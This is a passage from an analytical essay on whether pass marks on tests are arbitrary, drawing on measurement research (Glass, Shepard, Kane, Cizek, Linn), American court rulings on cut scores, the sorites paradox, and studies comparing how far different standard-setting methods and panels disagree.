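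It would be unfair to call the O'Hare meeting capricious, because the panelists knew the subject, had a definite purpose and had discussed it. But the organisers had to make many small choices, such as the seven percentages, and some of these could have changed the result without anyone being able to say which choice was correct. Even the size of the panel varied, with seventeen people rating the life insurance test but only fifteen rating the accident and health test, because two had to leave to catch their flights.

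Glass describes a panel that seems to have had a harder task. In the mid-1970s, nine judges went through NAEP's questions on citizenship and social studies. For each question, they said what percentage of correct answers nationally would "satisfy" them. They made more than 5,000 judgments in three days. If that total counts each judge's answers separately, each judge made about 185 a day, or about one every two and a half minutes over an eight-hour day.

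People can often judge a short question quickly, so the judges' speed matters less than their lack of a purpose to judge against. Nobody was going to pass or fail, and "satisfy" didn't tell the judges what the pupils needed the knowledge for. The insurance panelists could ask whether a client would suffer if an agent didn't know something. The social studies judges had no comparable question, so more time might have made them more confident without giving them better reasons.

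### Two people near the line

Shepard didn't think careful procedure had refuted Glass. She saw the methods as ways of gathering information and drawing attention to choices, so that "necessarily arbitrary decisions" would be as considered as possible. Even a panel that does this well can't avoid the problem Linn describes: people just above the cut score are virtually indistinguishable from people just below it, so decisions about them have poor validity.

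For instance, suppose the cut score is 70 and the typical chance error in a person's score is 3 marks. Over many versions of the test, Ann would average 71 and Ben would average 69. On any one version, Ann has about a 37 percent chance of failing, and Ben has the same chance of passing. Ann will pass and Ben will fail about 40 percent of the time, the opposite will happen about 14 percent of the time, and otherwise they will get the same result. Someone who averages 79 would fail only about once in seven hundred attempts.

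A longer test would reduce chance error, so Ann would pass more often and Ben would fail more often. But they would still be only two marks apart, and their employers might never notice the difference. Even a perfect test would have to give very different results to people who are almost equally competent.

Shepard is right about this, but it would be just as true if the panel had had conclusive reasons for choosing exactly 70, or if the pass mark were 65, for a different Ann and Ben. Her point is an objection to dividing a continuum into two categories at all, and it doesn't show that anybody chose the number badly. It applies to speed limits and voting ages as well, although a voting age at least has the advantage that an official can check a person's age on a birth certificate, whereas a bad day can lower a test score. A panel that has answered the charge of caprice therefore still has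 to explain why anyone needs a pass mark.

### What American courts accept

Someone who fails an exam usually has to judge the panel's decision without having seen the panel at work. American judges often face the same problem when they review government agencies' decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Merriam-Webster illustrates the phrase with a 1955 case, *Irvin v. Hobby*, in which the court said that an agency's finding would be arbitrary and capricious if the record gave it no substantial basis.

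Judges applying this test allow discretion. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration choosing between several safety technologies for aeroplanes. The agency has ample legal authority to choose, but it must give reasons for preferring one technology to another. This is close to Popham's distinction, except that the agency must state its reasons and can't merely point out that reasons are possible.

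In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court asked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Regulators had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because they expected carmakers to install belts that drivers could easily detach. They had not properly considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court held that their decision was arbitrary and capricious.

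Courts have applied the test to numbers too. In *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982), a federal appeals court said that an agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air". But the court would accept a figure that reflected informed discretion and wasn't patently unreasonable when an agency had to draw a line somewhere. Shepard used the same thin-air metaphor for Angoff's judges. Presumably the court would have wanted to know what those judges had learned and discussed before they chose a number.

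Employment tests fall under a different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If a test excludes a disproportionate share of a racial group or of women, the employer has to justify it. In 1978, the year of Glass's article, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines give no formula for setting a cutoff score, but say it should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". They allow a higher cutoff if the employer ranks applicants by a properly validated test and those below the cutoff would have little chance of being hired. The employer should still consider the effect on the groups the higher cutoff excludes.

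In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), New York City failed to justify the passing score on its written exam for entry-level police jobs. More than 36,000 people had taken the exam in 1979, and the city set the passing score at 94 to produce about as many eligible candidates as it needed. Black and Hispanic applicants passed at much lower rates than white applicants. The appeals court said the city's method would have been acceptable if the exam had been good enough to rank candidates by their ability to do the job, but the city hadn't shown that it was. Many of those who passed had scored within a few points of the passing score, so small differences mattered a lot. The court thought the exam's content was adequate for some uses, but it ruled against the way the city had used the scores.

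The judges said that an employer could rely on a professional estimate of the ability the job requires, which is roughly what an Angoff panel provides, or at the very least look for a logical "break-point" in the distribution of scores. They didn't ask for a uniquely correct number. The second suggestion is weaker, because a gap between two clusters of candidates doesn't show that the lower cluster can't do the job. But few people score just above or below a cut score placed in a gap, so there are fewer pairs like Ann and Ben.

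The courts upheld a cut score in *Lanning v. SEPTA* after two appeals. SEPTA, the public transport authority for the Philadelphia area, required applicants to its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. About 60 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women passed. The time corresponded to an aerobic capacity of 42.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. SEPTA's consultant, an exercise physiologist, had first favoured 50, but lowered it to 42.5 because he thought the higher figure would have a "draconian" effect on women.

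In 1999 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge, who it thought had been too lenient with SEPTA. SEPTA had to show that its cutoff measured the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. The trial judge ruled for SEPTA again, and in 2002 the appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that people who passed the run met a set of physical standards for the job at rates between 70 and 90 percent, while those who failed it met them at rates between 5 and 20 percent.

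This is strong evidence that the run was related to the work, but much weaker evidence for a limit of 12 minutes in particular, because it compares everyone who passed with everyone who failed, including people far from the limit. It doesn't show how an applicant who took 12 minutes and 10 seconds would have done as an officer, and a limit of 12 and a half minutes might have produced a similar contrast. The majority in effect accepted an underdetermined cut score once SEPTA had shown that it was within a reasonable range.

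The two cases suggest that outsiders can sometimes tell a capricious cut score from a merely judgmental one, provided someone recorded how it was set. Cizek notes that the 1985 edition of the testing profession's standards required test makers to report their method, their rationale for the cut score and the participants' qualifications. Courts are a less reliable check on the whole field, because Title VII applies only when a test affects protected groups unequally. A careless cut score that fails all these groups at the same rate may never reach a judge under that law.

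Records can also mislead, since a board can choose a number first and find reasons afterwards. Courts reviewing federal agencies guard against this by upholding a decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave for it (*SEC v. Chenery*, 1943). Nedelsky's advice to settle his adjustable constant in advance served a similar purpose. Employers defending a test under Title VII can use later evidence, and SEPTA commissioned some of its statistical studies after the lawsuit had begun. Such evidence can show that a cut score is defensible, but not that the people who chose it had good reasons at the time. If the liberal guy commissioned a study that supported two-thirds, his pass mark would be defensible, even though he had chosen it by luck.

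## Is there a correct cut score to be found?

A panel whose reasons allow any cut score from 62 to 70 might lack information. Perhaps one of those scores is correct, and a larger panel or a better method would find it. Richard Jaeger wrote in 1989, in a passage that Cizek quotes, that early standard setters often assumed there was a "right answer" and treated the search for it like estimating a population parameter.

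A population parameter is a fixed but unknown number, such as the average height of all Norwegian adults. A random sample gives an estimate of it, and a larger sample usually gives a closer one. On this view, judges are like the people in the sample. If their individual cut scores have a standard deviation of 6 marks, the average of 9 judges has a standard error of 6/√9 = 2 marks. With 36 judges, the standard error falls to 1 mark. Cizek repeats Jaeger's warning that this formula holds only if the organisers pick judges independently and at random, which they often don't.

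Even with a random sample of judges, the average only estimates what everyone eligible for the panel would have said. If every teacher in a state habitually asked for 70 percent, a panel of a thousand teachers would arrive at 70 with almost no standard error. The result would show how common the habit was, but it wouldn't show whether 70 was a good pass mark.

By the 1980s, leading specialists had stopped looking for a correct cut score outside the panel of judges. Shepard wrote in 1984 that the standard was "a psychological construct in the judges' minds", and Jaeger agreed that if a right answer existed anywhere, it was there. Michael Zieky went further in *A Historical Perspective on Setting Standards* (1995). Linn quotes him as saying that there is no "true" standard to find, even by applying "the right method, in the right way, with enough people".

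Some researchers still treat standard setting as measurement. O'Malley, Mueller and colleagues (2010), in *Standard-Setting Methods as Measurement Processes*, argue that it measures the panelists' idea of a performance at the threshold. They compare it to psychophysical scaling, in which researchers use people's judgments to work out how they perceive things such as loudness. On this view the cut score is an estimate of the panelists' idea, which is a good reason to care whether they are consistent. But an accurate measurement of what a panel thinks doesn't show that the panel is right, as the teachers with their 70 percent illustrate.

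### Mastery as a switch and mastery as a slope

The estimation view works best if mastery is all or nothing. Shepard quotes the specialists Davis and Diamond, who wrote in 1974 that "partial mastery" was as self-contradictory as "partial uniqueness". Suppose they were right, and every pupil either has a skill or lacks it. Masters answer 90 percent of the questions correctly because they sometimes slip. Nonmasters guess among four options and get 25 percent right.

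On a test of ten questions, a cut score of 7 would fail about 1.3 percent of the masters and pass about 0.35 percent of the nonmasters. If the two groups are equally large and the two mistakes equally bad, no other cut score does better. A statistician can work this out without asking anyone what counts as mastery, because the model already divides the pupils into masters and nonmasters.

Now suppose pupils' true percentages are spread continuously from 25 to 90. The statistician can still estimate each pupil's percentage, but can't count mistakes until somebody decides which percentage is high enough. More data would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't help with that decision. Most specialists, including Glass, thought nearly all skills worth testing were continuous, so they could rarely use the simpler model.

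### Heaps and pass marks

When competence varies along a continuum, every cut score can seem as bad as every other. One mark never turns an incompetent candidate into a competent one, so it seems not to matter whether the cut score is 5 or 6, or 6 or 7, and so on up to 95. Philosophers call this kind of argument the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never creates a heap, so it seems that a million grains are not a heap either. That conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what it is.

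Kit Fine's 1975 answer fits pass marks well. People can make a vague word such as "heap" or "competent" precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement using the word is true if it is true under all of them. If the acceptable cut scores run from 62 to 70, a candidate at 75 passes under all of them and is competent, while a candidate at 55 fails under all of them and is not. A candidate at 66 passes under some and fails under others, so it is neither true nor false that this candidate is competent. Every acceptable cut score draws the line at some mark, so it is true that there is a mark where competence begins, but it is not true of any particular mark that competence begins there.

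Timothy Williamson argued in 1994 that a vague word has an exact boundary, but that nobody can know where it is. If he was right, a correct cut score exists, as the early standard setters believed, but they were wrong to think they could find it. The two theories differ on the candidate at 66, but under both a cut score of 5 is wrong. So even if nobody can identify a correct cut score, it doesn't follow that any score will do.

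Kane and Kane (2018), in *Standard Setting 101*, give an example from American food assistance. The limit on a recipient's gross monthly income was $1,307, and someone who earned a dollar more was in practice just as likely to go hungry. But it was clear that someone with no income needed the help and someone earning $20,000 a month didn't.

This answers anyone who thinks that all cut scores are equally bad, but Glass didn't quite think that. He described skills as running from complete absence to "conspicuous excellence", so he allowed for clear cases at both ends. He doubted that anyone could say much about the levels in between, and for some purposes he may have been right. The defensible range for a parent's minimum reading score could be enormous, while the range for a secretary's typing speed would be narrower. An argument about heaps can't establish how wide the range is, because that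 depends on the test and its purpose.

The edges of the range are vague too. If 62 is defensible, it is hard to explain why 61 isn't. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. A board that chooses 66 can mostly ignore it, because 66 is inside the range wherever the edges are. But a board that wants 61 for another reason, such as a teacher shortage, can always say that 61 is only one mark below a score everyone accepts.

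### What replaced the minimal lethal dose

Glass took his comparison between minimal competence and the "minimal lethal dose" from J. W. Trevan's *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (1927). At the Wellcome laboratories in Kent, Trevan gave mice various doses of cocaine in proportion to their weight. For a 20-gram mouse, a dose of less than about 0.28 milligrams hardly ever killed, and a dose of 0.9 milligrams nearly always did. Between these doses the death rate rose smoothly, because some mice could survive more of the drug than others.

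One author might use "minimal lethal dose" to mean the dose that killed an occasional animal, while others meant the dose that killed half of them or all of them. The largest of these doses was nearly four times the smallest for cocaine and about twenty times the smallest for dysentery toxin. Two toxicologists could therefore publish very different numbers without either making a laboratory mistake.

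Glass quotes Trevan's criticism of the term but doesn't mention in that passage Trevan's proposed replacement, the median lethal dose, which kills half of a large group of animals. Trevan abbreviated it to LD50, and toxicologists still use it. For cocaine in his mice, it was about 0.49 milligrams.

Trevan had good reasons for choosing a point near the middle. If 15 mice out of 30 die, the dose was almost certainly between 0.43 and 0.58 milligrams, but if all 30 die, it could have been any large dose. The middle is also easier to find, since a researcher can close in on it by trial without mapping the whole curve. These reasons rule out 1 percent and 99 percent but don't single out 50, so the LD50 is a convention, though a well-chosen one. In Trevan's own calculations the relative error was smallest at a death rate of 40 percent and hardly changed between 20 and 60. He also admitted that the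 arithmetic mean of the individual lethal doses was in theory a better average than the median.

Toxicologists found no natural threshold, so they agreed on a clearly defined number, the LD50. This doesn't answer Glass, because the LD50 does a different job from a pass mark. It describes how poisonous something is, and nobody thinks that 0.48 milligrams of cocaine is safe for a mouse because the LD50 is 0.49. A laboratory comparing the strength of two batches of a drug needs a fixed point on the curve, and almost any point near the middle would serve if everyone used it. A licensing board has to separate the people it should license from the people it shouldn't, and it can't do that just by agreeing on a number.

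The LD50 also depends on the animals. Trevan measured insulin in a similar way, by finding the dose that gave half the mice convulsions, and on one occasion his mice needed 54 percent more insulin than usual. He therefore recommended testing most substances alongside a standard sample. Glass wanted people to use test scores in a similar way, to compare one group or year with another. The history of toxicology supports Glass's proposal to do without cut scores at least as well as it supports his critics, although it also shows that people can have good reasons for a convention.

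Anyone who classifies chemicals by their LD50s must still choose cut scores to decide where one class ends and the next begins. According to *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)* (Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues, 2021), the LD50 is still used to classify chemicals, but these classes may have little relevance because the LD50 doesn't show how the effect changes with the dose. Two poisons could have the same LD50 even though half that dose kills 1 percent of animals in one case and 20 percent in the other.

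### Cizek's rules

People still called particular standards wrong after specialists had given up on the idea of a true standard. Review panels from the National Academy of Education in 1993 and the National Research Council in 1998 concluded that the procedure for setting NAEP's achievement levels was "fundamentally flawed". Linn lists Cizek and Michael Kane among the experts who defended it. Each had an account of what makes a cut score good or bad if it isn't an estimate of anything.

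In 1993, Cizek defined standard setting as following a rational system of rules. He compared it to due process, the legal principle that the state must follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. His definition does not refer to a true cut score or a real boundary between competent and incompetent people. A candidate who fails can still complain that the organisers broke their own rules or chose irrational ones.

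The comparison with a trial is imperfect, though. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. John Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice in 1971 and contrasted it with a fair lottery, where no result is correct in advance and any result of the draw is fair. A cut score seems to fall between the two. No exact mark is correct in advance, but some marks would be absurd however carefully a panel chose them. In New Jersey, for example, a recognised method gave a mathematics cut score that passed every pupil.

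Cizek could reply that a system of rules with absurd results isn't rational. That seems reasonable, but it means checking the rules against their results, so the rules are no longer the only test. The same follows from his 1996 module, where he describes the panel's number as a recommendation that the authority in charge must then approve, adjust or reject. If the panel followed all the rules and the authority still rejects its number, the authority needs a reason that isn't about the rules.

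### Kane's bounds

Kane treats a cut score as part of a claim that somebody has to support. He set out the assumptions behind this claim in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994) and developed the idea in a chapter of *Standard Setting in Education*, edited by Blömeke and Gustafsson (2017). A board that announces a pass mark is claiming that the performance standard suits the board's decision, and that people at or above the mark have generally reached that standard while people below it generally haven't. Kane agrees that nobody discovers or estimates a standard, and writes that "it does not exist until it is set". He therefore asks whether a standard achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks, rather than whether it is accurate.

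Kane thinks a bad procedure can discredit a cut score, but a careful one isn't enough on its own to justify it. The board should also check whether the judges' ratings are consistent and whether the results agree with outside evidence, such as how candidates do later on. Most importantly, it should look for upper and lower bounds on the cut score. By analogy, the number of life jackets on a ferry has a firm lower bound of one per person on board, and a looser upper bound at the point where they get in the way.

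To show how tight such bounds can be, Kane borrows the curves that medical researchers use to relate the dose of a drug to its effect. He draws three, all of the form

effect = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − 30)))

where x is the dose and a is the steepness. Each curve reaches half of the full effect at a dose of 30. In the steepest, with a = 2, the effect goes from 10 percent to 90 percent between doses of about 29 and 31, so a doctor who wants most of the effect without a needlessly high dose has little to decide. With a = 0.2, the same rise takes from 19 to 41. With a = 0.05, the effect only goes from 18 to 82 percent over the whole graph, from a dose of 0 to a dose of 60, and the curve barely hints at where to put a standard. Kane and Kane think important examinations usually look like this last case.

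Strong evidence can also leave a wide range of possible cut scores. Kane cites research on exercise in which people who met the guideline of 150 minutes of moderate activity a week had a 31 percent lower death rate. The reduction was 39 percent for people who did three to five times as much, and then it levelled off. He takes the critical range to run from 150 minutes to 750 or more. In June 1998, almost 30 million Americans became clinically overweight overnight when the National Institutes of Health changed the cut scores for body mass index, a measure based on weight and height. The committee behind the change had extensive research linking higher scores to heart disease and diabetes. Kane thinks this research justified the general location of the cut scores, but he calls their exact values "a bit arbitrary".

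Kane admits that evidence usually fits a range of cut scores, and he suggests measuring how arbitrary a standard is by the width of that range. This improves on asking whether cut scores are arbitrary, because it treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which a board can reduce through research. He also argues that any point in a narrow range is good enough for making policy. That is easier to accept for exercise, where someone who manages 149 minutes instead of 150 loses almost nothing, than for a licensing test, where a candidate who falls one mark short can't enter the profession until they pass a later attempt.

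Kane's approach also depends on knowing what the cut score is for. He asks whether a graduation test in mathematics should aim at future engineers, future sociologists or pupils who are going straight to work. Until the state answers, it can't say what cut score would be too low or too high. Even clear purposes may conflict. Protecting the public might require a cut score of at least 68, while finding enough practitioners requires one of 64 or less. Georgia was in roughly this position with its teacher certification test. In such a case no cut score meets both requirements, so the state has to give up part of one aim, and it can't decide which from evidence about test scores.

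## How far judges and methods disagree

Setting the same cut score twice, with a different method or different judges, shows roughly how wide Kane's range is in practice. Andrew and Hecht did this in 1976 for a national exam that certified workers in the health professions. Eight judges from the committee that had written the exam's 180 four-option questions used Nedelsky's method at one meeting and Ebel's at another. Andrew and Hecht balanced the order of the methods and the halves of the test so that memories of the first meeting wouldn't distort the second. The passing score was 69 percent correct under Ebel's method and 46 percent under Nedelsky's, a difference of about 41 questions.

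Glass wanted to know what this meant for candidates, but he didn't have their scores, so he assumed a distribution. He supposed that the average question was one that half the candidates would get right, which gave a mean of 90. For the spread, he took the range from 45, the average score from pure guessing, to a perfect 180. He divided it by six, because nearly all of a bell curve lies within three standard deviations of its mean:

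(180 − 45) / 6 = 22.5

The Ebel method's cut score of about 124 questions is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so about 7 percent of candidates would pass. The Nedelsky method's cut score of about 83 is 0.3 standard deviations below the mean, so about 63 percent would pass.

Glass's assumptions are slightly inconsistent. The midpoint between 45 and 180 is 112.5, so a curve centred on 90 puts some candidates well below the guessing score and almost nobody near the top. If the mean were 112.5, the pass rates would be about 30 and 91 percent. The figures of 7 and 63 percent shouldn't be treated as findings, but the gap between them is hard to remove by changing the assumptions. It would be small only if few candidates scored between 46 and 69 percent.

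Shepard reports that the study's two groups of judges broadly agreed when they used the same method. She also cites a 1980 study by Skakun and Kling in which Nedelsky's method would have failed 23 percent of general surgery candidates and a variant of Ebel's would have failed 46 percent.

### Changing the judges, changing the method

In 1980 Richard Jaeger and three colleagues asked separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counsellors to set passing scores on a North Carolina test. Linn reports that, depending on the panel, these scores would have failed between 9 and 30 percent of students in reading and between 14.4 and 71.1 percent in mathematics.

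These panels came from different occupations, so the gap may reflect a real disagreement about how much mathematics a student needs. Jaeger had earlier advised North Carolina to adopt the lowest standard that any of the groups set. In mathematics, that standard would fail about one student in seven, while the strictest panel's would fail five in seven. The rule produces a single standard, but anyone who adopts it has chosen in advance to prefer false positives to false negatives.

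In Kansas in 1981, Poggio, Glasnapp and Eros had independent samples of teachers each use one of four methods: Angoff's, Ebel's, Nedelsky's or contrasting groups. On a 60-question reading test for eighth-graders, the four passing scores were 28, 39, 43 and 48. The lowest would have failed just over 2 percent of pupils and the highest about 29 percent. The panels that rated the questions had about 25 judges each, so a few unusual judges are unlikely to explain the 20-question gap.

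In 1989 Jaeger collected 32 such comparisons of methods and, for each test, divided the highest failure rate by the lowest. The ratios ran from 1.00 to 29.75, with a median of 2.74, so in a typical case the strictest method would fail nearly three times as many people as the most lenient.

The median can be misread because each ratio divides the larger number by the smaller, so even chance differences between methods push the ratio above 1. A ratio of 3 could also mean failing 3 percent of candidates instead of 1 percent, or 60 percent instead of 20. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) adds that the ratios don't show which methods are strict, since Angoff's might be the highest in one comparison and the lowest in the next.

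A meta-analysis combined more than ninety comparisons of standard-setting methods from ten articles. It measured how far each method's cut score was from Angoff's, in units of the spread among the Angoff judges. When the analysis assumed that each method differs from Angoff's by a fixed amount, Nedelsky's method gave lower cut scores and two others gave higher ones. When it allowed the difference to vary from study to study, only Jaeger's method still differed significantly from Angoff's. Results varied at least as much within a method as between methods.

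Bontempo and colleagues thought this might free testing organisations to choose the easiest method to run. That seems too optimistic, because they had only ten studies and admit their analysis had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed real differences. And if results vary as much within a method as between methods, using only one method doesn't protect a candidate from chance variation in the cut score.

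### Kentucky's eighteen tests

Jaeger recommended using several methods and considering all the results, but this is expensive and few agencies do it. Kentucky used three methods in 2000, when it introduced 18 new school tests. One group of judges used the bookmark method, in which the organisers arrange the questions from easiest to hardest and each judge marks the place where a borderline pupil would start to get them wrong. Another group used the Jaeger-Mills method, in which judges assess pupils' completed test papers. The third method was contrasting groups. Committees of teachers then considered all three sets of results and recommended cut scores to the state board.

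Linn reports the percentage of pupils who would have counted as "proficient" or better. These are his figures for three of the elementary-school tests:

| Test | Bookmark | Jaeger-Mills | Contrasting groups | Committee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 56.5 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 31.2 |
| Social studies | 48.4 | 4.5 | 27.2 | 39.8 |

In reading, the committee's choice classed more pupils as proficient than any of the three methods would have, so it was plainly not a compromise between them. The committee may have had good reasons, since its members could also consider what the results would mean for schools. Across all 18 tests, its result was closest to the bookmark result 12 times, to contrasting groups 6 times, and never to Jaeger-Mills. Using three methods gave Kentucky more information, but someone still had to decide how much weight to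 give each.

Finished standards differ too. Linn cites H. D. Hoover's comparison of three commercial test batteries with NAEP. The three publishers' standards put 24, 40 and 55 percent of fourth-graders at proficient in reading, while NAEP's put 31 percent there. By one publisher's standards, the share of pupils proficient in mathematics fell from 41 percent in first grade to 5 percent in twelfth, while by another's it rose from 12 to 27 percent.

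### Do the methods define mastery differently?

If Hambleton was right that each method builds in its own definition of mastery, an expert can often predict which method will give the higher cut score. Nedelsky's borderline student, for example, can avoid certain bad mistakes, which is less than many people mean by competence. On this view, Andrew and Hecht's judges were not inconsistent, just as it is not inconsistent to call a man tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

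A study at the National Board of Medical Examiners illustrates Hambleton's point well. Hughes, Schumacher and Wright (1984), in *Estimating Criterion-Referenced Standards for Multiple-Choice Examinations*, had twelve medical educators judge questions from an 862-question exam and used their judgments to set cut scores by four methods. Angoff's method would have failed 8.3 percent of a reference group of final-year American medical students, Ebel's 6.0 percent, the Board's own method 3.5 percent, and a method called Essential Content 85.8 percent.

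The Essential Content method defines the standard differently from an Angoff total. Each judge labels some questions "essential", and the standard is the level at which a candidate has an even chance of correctly answering the hardest of them. A judge who labels one very difficult question essential therefore sets a very high standard, however easy the other essential questions are.

Shepard replied that users of the methods can't usually see this. Hambleton could work out what each procedure implied about competence, but a school board member had no guide for choosing a method that fit their idea of competence. She accepted that two measurements may differ if they are meant to measure different things. But educators called the results of these methods "mastery" or "minimal competence". She argued that the results should agree unless they are given different labels to show that the methods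 define mastery differently.

Colorado later used the label "proficient" for two different standards. According to Linn, the state reported pupils' results to parents in four levels, including "partially proficient" and "proficient". Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, schools then faced sanctions unless they were on course to make every pupil proficient by 2014. For that purpose, Colorado merged the two levels and called the result "proficient", so a child reported to parents as partially proficient counted as proficient in the federal figures.

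Shepard's argument is stronger than Hambleton's. Hambleton is right that a gap between two methods doesn't show that either is invalid, but his defence helps a board only if it knows which definition of mastery it is choosing. His defence also can't explain the whole gap, because Nedelsky's method lets judges record only a few probabilities. A judge who wants to record 0.8 has to record another value, even if their definition of mastery hasn't changed. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, thought this restriction might be a reason to question the method's use in some settings.

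### Treating the spread as error

Linn suggested that if nobody can say which method or panel is right, an agency can treat the differences between their results as error and report the size of that error. On Kentucky's elementary reading test, the standard deviation of the three methods' results was 21 percentage points. Across all 18 tests, the standard deviation ranged from about 4 to about 26 points. The figures in Linn's tables average about 13, although his text gives an average of 10.8.

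"Error" here means roughly how far the result might have moved if the organisers had chosen another method, since there may be no correct cut score to compare it with. The size of the error therefore depends on which methods they count as serious alternatives. For the medical exam, the standard deviation of the failure rates is 2.4 percentage points across the first three methods, but 40 if Essential Content is included.

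Linn thought the federal targets made no sense given errors of this size. A state that began with half its pupils proficient had to gain about 4 points a year to reach 100 percent in time, and even the smallest of Kentucky's errors was that big. This criticism is a little unfair, because a state that keeps the same cut score makes roughly the same error every year and can still see whether its pupils are improving. But it can't compare its percentage with another state's, and Linn concluded that the word "proficient" had become meaningless.

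To measure how much a cut score depends on the judges alone, Linn borrowed an idea that Lee Cronbach had proposed in 1971 for checking the content of tests. Two panels of equally qualified judges, with equally capable leaders, would each set a cut score for the same test independently, using the same method and instructions. A single panel can't show this, because its members usually discuss their ratings and influence each other, and the discussion leader may influence them too.

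Educational Testing Service began using two panels for the Praxis tests, which many American states use to license teachers. Each panel had up to 25 educators from several states. Tannenbaum (2011), in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series Tests*, reports that on 16 tests the two panels' recommended cut scores differed by about 0.9 to 4.3 points, with an average of 2.6. These gaps are far smaller than those in Kansas or Kentucky.

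This is good evidence that comparable panels can reach similar averages, but the test was easier than the one Linn had in mind. The same researcher led both panels, and the second panel received the first one's written description of a minimally qualified teacher. The results show that two groups can turn the same description into similar numbers, but a second panel that had to write its own description might have set a higher or lower standard.

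Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, looked at six standard-setting exercises with three panels each. In some, the choice of panel made almost no difference to the cut score, but in four of the six, differences between panels were a large part of the total error. They concluded that the variation within one panel is only a lower bound on the variation to expect if the organisers repeated the exercise.

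Two panels can arrive at the same cut score even when the judges within each panel disagree. If half the judges on each panel wanted a cut score of 50 and the other half wanted 80, both panels would average 65, a score that no judge wanted. Shepard advised organisers to find out why judges disagreed before averaging their scores.

### Training, feedback and newer methods

Judges today usually have more help than Andrew and Hecht's did. They often train on sample questions, see each other's ratings, discuss them and then rate the questions again. Judges tend to agree more when they share a definition of the borderline candidate and discuss their estimates. Discussion also tends to raise the cut score, while information about how real candidates performed tends to lower it, so the cut score can depend on which kinds of help the organisers provide.

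*Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues, 2025) compared the pass marks set by two panels at a Malaysian university. Each panel had six dental specialists, and the panels were matched on characteristics such as experience and discipline. After training, both panels rated the same questions in three rounds, with feedback between rounds and a discussion before the last one. For 20 multiple-choice questions, the typical pass mark under Angoff's method was 49.75 percent in one panel and 66.12 percent in the other, so a student would have needed 10 correct answers to pass by the first panel's standard and 14 by the second's.

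The middle half of each panel's ratings spanned only about 3 points, but the two panels were 16 points apart. Looking at only one panel would therefore have given a false impression of agreement. Discussion seems to have helped the members of each panel agree with one another. The panels also had different leaders, which Linn had identified as a possible source of disagreement.

The panels came closer on ten short-answer questions. Their Angoff pass marks were 51.75 and 58 percent, and under Ebel's method both had a median of 49.5. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Norcini and Shea in which four panels gave highly consistent passing scores for two medical exams. The panels in Ho and colleagues' own study were small and new to standard setting, so one shouldn't give the 16-point difference too much weight. But small panels of busy specialists are common in professional education.

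A larger comparison, *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018), examined the cut scores that nine schools had set for the same 49 multiple-choice questions. Four schools set the cut score at 50 percent, one at 55 and four at 60, although their students performed about equally well. A student with 27 correct answers would have passed at some schools and failed at others.

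A range of 10 points is modest for this literature, but the schools agreed much less about individual questions. The correlation between two schools' ratings, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly about which questions were harder, ranged from −0.12 to 0.63. Judges overestimated how well borderline students would do on the hard questions and underestimated how well they would do on the easy ones. These errors partly cancel out in a total, which may be why the cut scores were closer than the ratings.

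One school gave 39 of the 49 questions a rating of 50 percent, regardless of how hard they were. It was nominally using Angoff's method, but judges who give almost every question the same rating have nearly gone back to using a fixed percentage. Only three of the schools held a session beforehand to agree on what a borderline student was like.

Different methods sometimes agree fairly closely. For the 2017 Korean medical licensing exam, *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts* (2020) gives cut scores of 63.5 percent under a modified Angoff method, 66.4 under a modified Ebel method and 61.9 under Hofstee's compromise method. The methods disagreed more on Korea's exam for radiological technologists. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (2018), Park, Ahn and colleagues had six professors set standards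 for its 250 questions. The cut scores were 62 under Hofstee's method, 62.2 under Ebel's, 64.49 under the bookmark method and 71.27 under Angoff's. The professors' Angoff ratings thus produced a cut score above 70, the highest they had said they could accept when using Hofstee's method.

Repeating the ratings can bring judges closer together, but it can also shift the group's cut score. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (2022), Korean judges rated 320 questions in five rounds. Their ratings moved closer together, and their cut score fell from 217 correct answers to 198. It had nearly stopped changing by the fourth round, which suggests that the later figure was more considered. With only one round, the pass mark would have been 19 questions higher.

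According to *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), one aim of newer methods was to reduce the mental effort of imagining a borderline examinee and estimating this person's success on each question. With the bookmark method, judges place a bookmark in a booklet of questions instead of choosing a probability for every question. But *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* (Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) found that the cut score shifted with the difficulty of the questions in the booklet. Judges with a consistent idea of the borderline examinee should move their bookmarks to compensate, but a judge who tends to put the bookmark about two-thirds of the way through any booklet won't.

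Training and feedback have therefore reduced disagreement among judges on the same panel, but the evidence is mixed on whether they have reduced disagreement between panels. Newer methods have increased the number of different cut scores an agency can arrive at.

### Disagreement and arbitrariness

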